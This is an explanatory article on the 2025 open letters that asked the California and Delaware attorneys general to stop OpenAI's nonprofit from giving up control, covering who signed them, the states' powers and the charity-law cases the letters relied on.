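# Open letters to the California and Delaware attorneys general on OpenAI's restructuring

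## OpenAI's structure, the planned change and the attorneys general's powers

In 2025 AI researchers, former OpenAI employees, law professors and economists signed a series of open letters about who should control OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity's board still governed the whole enterprise when the company proposed to end that arrangement. The first letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), sent on 17 April, asked the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, to stop the change. More than thirty people signed it, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*. OpenAI revised its plan in May, further letters followed, and in October both offices let the revised plan proceed on conditions.

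The choice of addressees follows from what kind of body OpenAI was.

### The charity and the company beneath it

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. They worried that Google, which had bought the leading laboratory DeepMind, would be the first to build an extremely powerful AI and would answer to its shareholders for how it used it. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must use its money and property for the purpose its founders write into its articles of incorporation. OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, and more than $100 million in computing credits and discounts.

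The charity's purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". By artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This wording is newer than the charity. In its founding announcement, OpenAI promised to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit. The sentence that the signatories quote is in amended articles that OpenAI filed in April 2020. Those articles also rule out "the private gain of any person", the phrase behind the April letter's title.

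People who manage something on behalf of others owe them a fiduciary duty, which means acting in their interests rather than one's own, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a charity owe it to the charitable purpose and, through it, to the people the charity exists to help. In OpenAI's case those people are all of humanity. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

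By 2019 donations no longer covered the cost of the research. OpenAI (2019) said in *OpenAI LP* that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, supercomputers and staff, and that it knew of no legal form that would let it raise that much and still serve the mission. It therefore created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The company raised over $100 million in its first round and $1 billion from Microsoft later that year. It started as a limited partnership but was a limited liability company (the LLC) by the time of the letters.

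The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business through OpenAI GP LLC, a manager entity that the nonprofit wholly owned. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, a holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. These stakes determined how the money was divided, but the nonprofit's control did not depend on the size of its stake. It held about 2 percent of the equity, according to 2023 reporting used in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), and had a right to all profits above the caps.

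The LLC's operating agreement, which bound every investor and employee, said that the duty to the mission and the principles in the 2018 OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI put a warning to this effect in large purple boxes at the top of its investor and employee paperwork. It also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

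In November 2023 the board exercised its formal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it could not enforce the decision. Most of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and he did. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote repeatedly to both attorneys general. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, concluded from the episode that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit and argued that it should lose that status. He thought any for-profit body that took control should pay a premium for it to a nonprofit entirely separate from OpenAI. The 2025 signatories shared the worry about a weak board but wanted the nonprofit to keep control and use it.

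### The plan of December 2024

In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to move control of its core business out of the nonprofit. OpenAI published its own account of the plan on 27 December, in a post titled *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. The LLC would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the LLC for shares in the new corporation, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff to pursue charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

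The post does not state that the nonprofit would give up control, a gap that The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) noted at the time. But if the company runs and controls the business, the nonprofit has nothing left to run. Delaware's attorney general later said the proposal would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit activities.

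A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding document. Its directors must balance that benefit against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of other people the company affects. OpenAI proposed to make its mission the stated benefit, which would have kept the mission's wording but changed its legal weight. Under the LLC's agreement, the mission came first, whatever the cost to investors. If directors of a PBC must choose between releasing a profitable product now and spending another six months on safety tests, they may choose the tests, but they may also decide that investors' interests justify the release.

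Outsiders have few ways to challenge that decision. In the May follow-up to the April letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), five authors wrote that only significant shareholders can enforce a Delaware PBC's public benefit in court, and that there is no reported case of them doing so in the more than ten years since Delaware passed the law. One of the five, Michael Dorff of the UCLA School of Law, has written a book on PBCs.

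OpenAI gave its reasons in the December post and again in an April 2025 court filing. The main reason was that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The second was hiring, since every significant competitor could offer recruits ordinary shares, while OpenAI offered an unfamiliar interest in capped profits. OpenAI also wrote that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider" the interests of those who financed the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do much beyond controlling the company. It said the new plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

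Of these reasons, only the complaint that the board could not directly consider investors' interests concerns control of the company. Unfamiliar profit interests concern capital structure, meaning who holds what claim on the company's earnings, and a company can replace them with ordinary shares without changing who governs it. The April signatories emphasized this difference, and OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025 depended on it.

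OpenAI's fundraising made the restructuring urgent. In its filing, OpenAI told the court that if it failed to simplify its capital structure, terms demanded by investors in its recent rounds would let some withhold money they had promised and others reclaim what they had paid, with interest. OpenAI had closed a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and was raising another $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Tong (2025), in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported for Reuters that the company had to complete its transition by the end of 2025 to secure the larger round. Obsolete counted over $46 billion raised since October 2024, and investors could reportedly ask for most of it back if OpenAI missed certain deadlines. A delay by either state could therefore cost the company a great deal of money, which gave both attorneys general leverage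 before either had filed anything in court.

### Why two state officials had a say

Shareholders can sue directors who betray them, but a charity has no shareholders, and members of the public who stand to benefit from its work usually cannot sue its directors. American states therefore rely on the attorney general, the state's chief law officer, to hold a charity's directors to account. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and in this case they are "all of humanity". Jennings had this role because OpenAI's founders had incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware.

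Bonta had authority because the charity operated in California. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. This covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as OpenAI does. The section also places "public benefit corporations" under the attorney general's supervision, but in California law these are nonprofit charities, unlike the for-profit Delaware PBC that OpenAI wanted to create.

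Both offices began by asking for information. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and told OpenAI in a letter that her office should see the terms of any deal before it closed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). She later hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction. In California, deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI on 6 December to ask how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth. He reminded the company that its articles "irrevocably dedicated" those assets to its charitable purpose.

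California's attorney general may order any person to testify under oath and hand over books, papers and evidence of assets under *Government Code section 12588*. The order has the force of a subpoena under *Government Code section 12589* if the office sends it at least 14 days ahead, and a court can enforce it.

An attorney general can also object to a transaction. When the reviews of OpenAI's plan ended, Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection, and California signed a memorandum in which it agreed not to object. This is formally a little different from approval, though Tong wrote that California "needs to approve" the plan and much of the press used that word. An objection carries the threat of a lawsuit, and few investors would want to close a deal of this size while a state was preparing to undo it in court.

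In such a suit the California office can recover its legal and expert costs from the defendants, but a court that finds the action frivolous may award costs to the charity instead. The office can also suspend or revoke a charity's registration. The best-known precedent for what a suit might win is Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and ended up giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Weissman had this case in mind when he estimated in October 2024 that OpenAI's for-profit side owed a premium of at least $30 billion. California nonprofits went further in a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, asking Bonta to sue, to halt the restructuring in the meantime, and to see that the charitable assets passed to independent nonprofits.

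A private person also needs the attorney general's permission, called "relator status", to sue in the state's name. Musk asked California for it while he was suing to block the restructuring. He had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a rival company, xAI. The attorney general's office refused in April 2025. It saw no public benefit in his action and noted that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. A consortium he led had bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI in February. OpenAI submitted the refusal to the federal judge in Musk's case on the day it became public, in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

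In the end, both offices used their power to set terms in return for not objecting to the restructuring. In California's memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025), for example, the parties agreed that the state must have 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, and that a San Francisco court will settle disputes. Such terms can bind a company more precisely than general charity law does.

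All these powers apply to the charity. Until October 2025, an attorney general could influence OpenAI's business through the nonprofit's directors, who answered to the state for how they used their control. If the December plan had gone through, the attorney general would have supervised a foundation that owned some shares, while the people building AGI answered to shareholders.

### Letters and official decisions

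- 9 October 2024: Jennings opens Delaware's review.
- 6 December 2024: Bonta's office asks OpenAI for information and sets 8 January as the deadline.
- 12 December 2024: Meta, a competitor, urges Bonta by letter to stop the conversion.
- 27 December 2024: OpenAI publishes its plan.
- 2 January 2025: Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that Jennings has told the court in Musk's case of her investigation.
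- April 2025: More than 50 leaders of California nonprofits petition Bonta.
- 14 April 2025: California refuses Musk relator status.
- 17 April 2025: The April letter goes to both attorneys general; its authors publish it on 23 April.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI (2025) announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- 12 May 2025: Five people send the May follow-up to both attorneys general.
- 15 May 2025: In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) defends the revised plan.
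- August 2025: A wider group publishes an open letter with seven questions for OpenAI.
- 27 October 2025: California and OpenAI date their memorandum of understanding.
- 28 October 2025: Delaware issues its Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI announces the new structure.
- November 2025: The group behind the April letter publishes its assessment of the outcome.

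## Who signed the letters, and who organised them

Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer were the April letter's main authors, according to Obsolete, which obtained the text before its release. Hedley, a lawyer who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, had recently left an AI policy job at Longview Philanthropy. Gandhi was political director of Encode AI, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Whitmer founded and ran Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). Encode also calls its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, a lead author. Obsolete's reporter, who praised the letter, disclosed that he had consulted for Longview in 2022 and held a residency at the Omidyar Network, one of Encode's funders.

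Thirty-five people and two organisations signed the letter. Ten of the people had worked at OpenAI, including Hedley. Eight were scholars of law and corporate governance, three were economists and three were AI researchers. Gandhi, Calvin and Whitmer signed as organisers, and most of the remaining eight came from advocacy groups. The organisers also sent the letter to the nonprofit's own directors.

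### Ten people who had worked at OpenAI

Not for Private Gain listed each former employee's years at OpenAI beside their name. Five of the ten had also joined a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company earlier that month.

| Signatory | Years at OpenAI | Joined the brief in Musk's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley | 2017–2018 | No |
| Nisan Stiennon | 2018–2020 | No |
| Jacob Hilton | 2018–2023 | Yes |
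| Gretchen Krueger | 2019–2024 | Yes |
| Ryan Lowe | 2019–2024 | No |
| Girish Sastry | 2019–2024 | Yes |
| Steven Adler | 2020–2024 | Yes |
| Scott Aaronson | 2022–2024 | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2022–2024 | Yes |
| Anish Tondwalkar | 2023–2024 | No |

Their dates of employment limit what each of them could know at first hand. Hedley left before OpenAI had a for-profit company, while Stiennon and Hilton worked there when it created one in 2019. Six of the ten worked there throughout 2023, when Altman testified to the Senate and the board tried to dismiss him. They could describe what the company had promised its staff and how much the promise counted in practice. But nobody on the list worked there after 2024, and OpenAI published its plan only in the last days of that year. The signatories had to ask the attorneys general to find out how the board had reached its decision.

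Press reports disagreed about how many former OpenAI employees signed. Goldman (2025) counted nine in Fortune's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, because she left out Hedley, whose name is listed at the top with the organisers. AP News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025) has "Hedley and nine other ex-OpenAI workers", which matches the list.

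SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General* (2025) wrongly lists the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the researchers Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, and four anonymous current OpenAI employees as signatories of the April letter. The reporter seems to have mixed in an older open letter, "Right to Warn", which asked AI companies to protect whistleblowers. VentureBeat described that letter's signatories as eleven current and former OpenAI researchers, a DeepMind researcher who had come from Anthropic, and another who had left DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's quotations about inequality and manipulation also match "Right to Warn".

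Hedley told the Associated Press that he worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". He said he had watched OpenAI cut corners on safety testing and rush out products to stay ahead of competitors, and that under the new structure the pressure to do so would grow while nobody would still have the power to refuse. But he had left OpenAI seven years earlier, so he was observing its safety testing from outside. The letter introduces the decline in testing with the word "reportedly", which suggests that the signatories relied on published accounts rather than their own experience.

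Tondwalkar, a former software engineer on OpenAI's technical staff, pointed to the stop-and-assist commitment, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. He said that this commitment and the duty to the public could "vanish overnight" in a for-profit. Stiennon, also a former engineer there, thought that OpenAI might one day build technology "that could get us all killed", and credited the company with putting a nonprofit in charge. He believed the nonprofit could not give up that control without breaching its duty to humanity.

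Fortune (2025) reported that Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, had said the previous August that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. If he was right, OpenAI was already losing the employees most likely to object to a change of control, and the ten signatories came from that group.

### Professors, AI researchers and advocates

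The letter depends on claims about charity law and corporate law that an engineer cannot vouch for, so the eight scholars mattered to its credibility. Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig teach at Harvard Law School, Anu Bradford and Katharina Pistor at Columbia Law School, Samuel Brunson at Loyola University Chicago, Michael Dorff at UCLA, Marc Rotenberg at Georgetown and Kevin Werbach at the Wharton School. Dorff, who wrote a book on public benefit corporations, works closest to the dispute. The signatures show that eight specialists were willing to defend the argument in public, though not which parts of the 25-page letter each had checked. That public support was useful to two elected attorneys general deciding whether to threaten a lawsuit.

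Oliver Hart of Harvard and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia are Nobel laureates in economics. Hart won in 2016 for work on contract theory, which partly concerns who should decide when a contract does not cover what has happened. OpenAI's case raised that question, because nobody could write down in advance what the company should do with AGI. Hart called the proposed change "dangerous" and said it "should be resisted".

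Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago disputed OpenAI's claim that it needed the change to raise money. He wrote that a cap on returns at 100 times the capital invested hardly constrains fundraising, so the only reason left for moving control was to escape the duty to humanity. His point about fundraising is open to doubt, because OpenAI's recent investors had demanded a simpler capital structure. But ordinary shares would have met that demand without moving control, so OpenAI still needed to explain why control should move.

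Geoffrey Hinton is the best known of the three AI researchers. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and had left Google in 2023 to warn freely that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. The others were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. All three could speak with authority about whether the technology was important enough for its ownership to matter, but they had no special knowledge of OpenAI's finances or Delaware law.

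The signatures, however eminent the signatories, are also weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. The organisers were collecting support, and people who disagreed or had no opinion would not have signed. Learning the balance of opinion would have required a survey that included researchers who had not volunteered a view.

The advocates had a wide range of concerns. Sam Hiner signed for the Young People's Alliance, Joan F. Neal for NETWORK, a Catholic social justice lobby, and Ed Howard for the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego. Christabel Randolph came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Jason Green-Lowe from the Center for AI Policy and Jennifer Gibson from Psst.org. Arturo Béjar had led a user protection team at Facebook, and Reed Schuler listed an affiliation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Center for Humane Technology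 and the Tech Oversight Project signed as organisations. Few of the advocates could testify about OpenAI itself, and their role was to speak for the public, the nonprofit's beneficiary.

### The former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI on the claim that it had betrayed the charity he helped to found. On 11 April 2025, six days before the April letter went out, Lessig asked the judge to accept an amicus ("friend of the court") brief from twelve former OpenAI employees, which would let them offer information or argument without being parties to the case. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists them as the five in the table above together with Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most of the twelve had worked in AI safety, alignment research or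 policy.

According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the former employees wrote that the company had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who were worried about AI safety, and that some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because of it. Lessig wrote that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had relied on OpenAI's commitments, NBC San Diego reported. The former employees also argued in the brief that shareholders in control of the company would have an incentive to break its stop-and-assist commitment, and would race to catch up with a leading rival even if it meant cutting corners on safety.

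Markov added his own declaration, which accused Altman of lying to staff. OpenAI had required people who left to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their equity. Altman denied knowing about this, and documents bearing his signature later came to light. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" and that the Charter had been a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic recruits. By then he worked at Anthropic, a competitor, which is some reason for caution. However, he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that a win for Musk could cost him a lot of money. This is evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he read Altman's motives correctly.

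The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. She was deciding OpenAI's motions to dismiss, which test whether a claim is legally sound before anyone weighs the evidence, so recollections about recruitment were of little use. She had accepted an earlier brief from Encode, with Whitmer as one of its lawyers. Encode filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) at a different stage, when Musk was asking for an immediate order against the restructuring, and supported only that part of his request.

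The organisers of the April letter had already taken Musk's side on one question in court, but they had good reasons to keep the letter separate from his suit. He was a competitor of OpenAI, and California had just refused him relator status. Obsolete added that both attorneys general were Democrats and that Musk had become very unpopular with their party's voters. The signatories asked the two offices to act on their own authority, whatever happened in his case. They did use material from the case, including a 2015 email from Altman to Musk that Musk's lawyers had filed, and they cited the former employees' brief in a footnote.

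The signatories disagreed about Musk. Hedley told the Associated Press that some supported his lawsuit and others were "understandably cynical" about it. Hinton said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk". Markov, who did not sign the letter, wrote on X that the brief had nothing to do with Musk and concerned only the nonprofit's control of the company.

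OpenAI responded to the brief by saying that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, which was true of Markov. It said the same about the letter twelve days later. The organisers replied that none of the former employees who signed the letter worked there.

Seventeen former employees signed the letter, the brief or both. They are not a representative sample of the staff, and most of those who signed the brief came from the safety and policy teams, where belief in the nonprofit was likely to be strongest. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a demand that the board resign for dismissing Altman, but that doesn't show what staff thought of the restructuring either, because it was about a different decision. Employees who disliked the 2025 plan also had jobs and shares to lose by opposing it in public.

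### From five signatories to more than a hundred

The organisers replied within a week of OpenAI changing its plan on 5 May 2025. Not for Private Gain lists only five signatories to this follow-up: Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin, Dorff and Vivian Dong of LASST. None was an economist, AI researcher or Nobel laureate. The follow-up discusses what a controlling shareholder can make a PBC's directors do under Delaware law, and it cites Dorff's book. A specialist was more useful for that purpose than a list of famous names, and five people can agree on a text faster than thirty-five.

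The August letter had a different purpose from April's and more signatories. It put seven questions to OpenAI in public, so its force depended on how many people signed. Encode (2025) announced it on 4 August with more than 100 signatories, including more than 50 professors, dozens of nonprofits and nine former OpenAI staff. Hinton, Hart, Russell and Lessig signed again. New signatories included Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, the Taiwanese technologist Audrey Tang, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and the actor Stephen Fry, who brought publicity but no expertise on the subject. Futurism also pointed out Helen Toner, who as a board member had worked to remove Altman in November 2023. Unlike any of the April signatories, she could describe the nonprofit's control from experience as a director.

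Three groups organised the August letter: the April letter's lead authors, The Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI. The Midas Project is a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Its director, Tyler Johnston, said the aim was to take OpenAI's leaders at their word and ask them to "show the receipts". EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations in California, associated with the San Francisco Foundation.

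The coalition's involvement brought together two campaigns with different aims. In April, California's nonprofits had concentrated on getting a fair price for the charity's assets, while Hedley and his colleagues argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. Both could sign the August letter because it requested information they both needed from OpenAI. The August list is therefore broader than the April one, but it is weaker evidence of support for any particular remedy, since a person could want the seven questions answered without thinking that the nonprofit must keep control.

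The group returned to a small number of signatories for legal work. Five lawyers and advocates signed its September 2026 report on whether OpenAI was keeping to the terms it had agreed with the two states.

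## The April 2025 letter's legal argument

The signatories had to show more than that OpenAI's plan was unwise, because American judges rarely overrule a charity's directors for making a poor decision. They argued that the board had no legal power to give up control. Not for Private Gain reached that conclusion in four steps:

1. Under its articles of incorporation, OpenAI exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one means to that end.
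2. Directors of a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it, and may not take an action that clearly threatens it.
3. Control over how a leading company develops and releases AGI serves the purpose directly, and nothing the nonprofit could buy would serve it as well.
4. Giving up control would therefore breach the directors' duty and exceed the corporation's powers.

Even honest and careful directors cannot authorise an act beyond a corporation's powers, which lawyers call *ultra vires*, so the signatories did not need to accuse anybody of bad faith. They also did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly. In a footnote, Not for Private Gain explained that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from being a charity. The signatories thought it should not escape that promise under the kind of pressure its structure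 was meant to resist.

### Building AGI as a means

The signatories began by distinguishing OpenAI's purpose from building AGI. If the two were the same, almost anything that helped OpenAI raise money would serve its purpose. Under the Charter, OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI, and under the stop-and-assist commitment it may have to stop building AGI itself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2019 interview, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

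Courts in both states read a charity's articles much as they read a contract. Delaware judges look beyond the text only if it is ambiguous, while California judges consider outside evidence for any meaning the words can reasonably have. The signatories thought the plain text was enough, and its wording supports their view.

On the signatories' reading, building AGI is only a means to the nonprofit's purpose, so controlling a company that builds it is also only a means. Directors have a wide choice of means when a purpose describes an outcome. The signatories therefore had to show that no other use of the nonprofit's assets would serve that purpose as well. This cannot be determined from the articles, because it depends on how AI companies behave and what the nonprofit could achieve with money.

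### The Delaware duty

The special duty comes from *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court case about a family's charitable foundation. Fred Kirby had been the foundation's only member for eleven years, although its certificate of incorporation required at least three. He secretly made his wife and four children members, and they later voted his brother and two sisters off the board. Delaware's attorney general joined the siblings' lawsuit and also challenged a 1985 deal in which the foundation swapped 1.1 million Alleghany shares for 2.1 million American Express shares. Kirby was chairman of Alleghany, and all four directors who approved the swap for the foundation owned large blocks of Alleghany stock.

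The letter accurately quotes the justices, who wrote that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that any action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*. But it leaves out the sentence immediately before this passage, which says that a court cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's facially valid decisions, any more than it can a company's.

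The attorney general lost on every point. He wanted the justices to apply trust law, which almost forbids trustees to deal with themselves, but they applied corporate law, which is more flexible. They followed *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963), a dispute over a charity that had granted 55 percent of its assets to another charity. They found the share swap fair, partly because the foundation had to reduce its Alleghany stake by 1986 or pay a tax, and other buyers would probably have demanded a discount. They also left Kirby in charge, since nobody had proved that his secrecy cost the foundation money or enriched him.

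*Oberly* therefore establishes the duty but makes a breach hard to prove. Its facts also differ greatly from OpenAI's. The Kirby foundation owned 15 percent of Alleghany and did its charitable work by giving money away. When the justices considered whether its members should have voted on the swap, they reasoned that exchanging one portfolio for another of similar value did not substantially affect the foundation's purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit pursued its purpose mainly by governing a company. Trading that power for shares would completely change its work, so the reasoning that protected the Kirby swap would not help OpenAI much.

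### The California cases

California's judges have been stricter about charitable purposes. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), three trustees sued the other 23 to stop them from turning a college that trained doctors in osteopathy, which emphasizes manipulating muscles and joints, into a conventional medical school. The attorney general had declined to act because he thought the change would not harm the public interest. The Supreme Court of California called his test "clearly incorrect" because a charity's trustees may use donations only for the purposes they were given for, even if the public would benefit from something else.

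This principle counts against OpenAI's promise to fund health care, education and science, which are good causes but not the one in its articles. It also means that Bonta could not accept the plan simply because Californians would gain from it. But the judges held only that the three trustees could sue and that the facts they alleged, if true, amounted to a threatened breach of trust. They left the question of whether the teaching would change to a trial.

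The closest match to the December plan is *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). A Catholic charity had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 it leased the building for 25 years to a company of hospital entrepreneurs, who guaranteed annual rent of $800,000 for the first two years and $1 million after that. The charity planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people. The California Court of Appeal assumed that clinics were a desirable use of the money, but held that the charity's articles of incorporation committed it to running a hospital. The charity could keep the hospital, or give it up and lose its assets to successor organisations, but it could not keep the assets and do something else.

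OpenAI's plan was similar, since a business would take over the main activity while the charity spent its wealth on other good works. But a judge can easily tell whether a charity still runs a hospital, which was the activity named in Queen of Angels' articles. OpenAI's articles name an outcome, so a judge would need evidence, and probably expert witnesses, to decide whether AGI is more likely to benefit humanity with the nonprofit in control.

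It is also unclear how much weight the California cases would carry. *Holt* applies trust rules to charitable corporations, which Delaware's justices declined to do in *Oberly*. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its assets in California, so a California judge might first have to decide which standard bound its directors. The signatories described the duty as one that directors owe under Delaware law.

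### Why no price would do

The signatories argued that OpenAI's promise of a fair valuation was irrelevant because no sale price could leave the nonprofit equally able to pursue its purpose. Money can in principle buy influence over AI, but in practice nobody could buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit founded to keep nuclear technology safe selling its control over the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 and spending the proceeds on other charity. The comparison is fair to the plan OpenAI published, but would have been weaker if OpenAI had proposed to spend the money on AI safety. The signatories added that the nonprofit would receive nothing for its control under the plan, since it would merely exchange its existing economic interest for shares.

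The signatories based this claim on a dispute over the sale of Hershey Foods. In July 2002 the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for disadvantaged children, invited bids for its stake in the company. It held 77 percent of the votes and 31 percent of the common stock, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*. The trustees believed they had a duty to diversify the trust's assets, Education Week (2002) reported. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, obtained a temporary order against any sale, and the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania upheld it in *In re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002). The signatories read the court's decision to mean that even a premium for control would have been inadequate, because so few trusts own a controlling stake in a company of that kind.

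The Hershey case is thin support for the letter's argument. The appeal concerned a temporary order, which an appeal court upholds if the trial judge had any apparently reasonable grounds, according to LexPlug's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, a summary for law students. Convenience Store News' *Hershey Injunction Contested* reported that most legal experts following the case expected the order to be overturned. Fisher had also argued that a sale would harm the company's hometown. According to Herald-Standard's *Judge Issues Temporary Restraining Order Against Hershey Sale*, a proposed change in the law would have let trustees weigh a community's interests, freeing them from what they saw as a duty to maximise the trust's value. That suggests existing law did not clearly favour him.

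However, OpenAI's nonprofit had a stronger argument than the Hershey trust that control was valuable. Other investments could have provided the income the school needed, but ordinary investments do not bring the influence over AGI that the nonprofit needed.

### What OpenAI's leaders had said

Much of the letter quotes OpenAI. The most important quotations come from Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, in which he said that OpenAI's "unusual structure" kept it focused on its long-term mission. He gave five reasons. The nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit business, and its directors had to act for the mission. Most of them were independent and held no equity. Binding commitments capped investors' and employees' profits. Finally, "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The December plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI had not publicly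 explained who would own AGI afterwards. The signatories wanted the attorneys general to ask what had changed between May 2023 and September 2024 to make these safeguards obstacles.

The letter also cites OpenAI's earlier reasons for not wanting to be a public benefit corporation. When a user of the forum Hacker News asked Brockman about this in 2019, he answered that OpenAI needed to write its own rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit. In 2021, Altman told the journalist Ezra Klein that an incentive to make unlimited profit had made OpenAI "very nervous".

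Such statements can have legal weight. In *Queen of Angels*, the court noted that the charity had described itself as a hospital to tax authorities and when asking the public for donations, and held that this further bound it to its purpose. A Delaware judge would consider such statements only if the articles were ambiguous. Altman, however, was describing how OpenAI worked in 2023, and he did not promise the senators that it would never change. OpenAI could also say that it had learned something since, as Altman did when he explained the 2019 restructuring by saying that the company had not expected scale to matter so much. His testimony means that OpenAI has to give a reason for the change, but it does not rule out that OpenAI had one.

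### OpenAI's reasons and the signatories' answers

The signatories answered the reasons for restructuring that OpenAI had given in its December post and April court filing. They also answered one that they expected OpenAI to give, based on its March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

| OpenAI's reason | The signatories' answer |
|---|---|
| Competitors can offer ordinary shares to investors and recruits. | OpenAI chose a structure with competitive costs, and its purpose is not to win market share. |
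| Investors insist on a simpler capital structure. | OpenAI has not explained why simplifying it means removing the nonprofit's control. |
| The board cannot directly consider investors' interests. | It already can, as long as doing so advances the mission. |
| The nonprofit would be one of the best-resourced in history. | Its wealth would come from the stake it already has, and it is already free to make grants. |
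| America must build AGI before China does. | OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or the government. |

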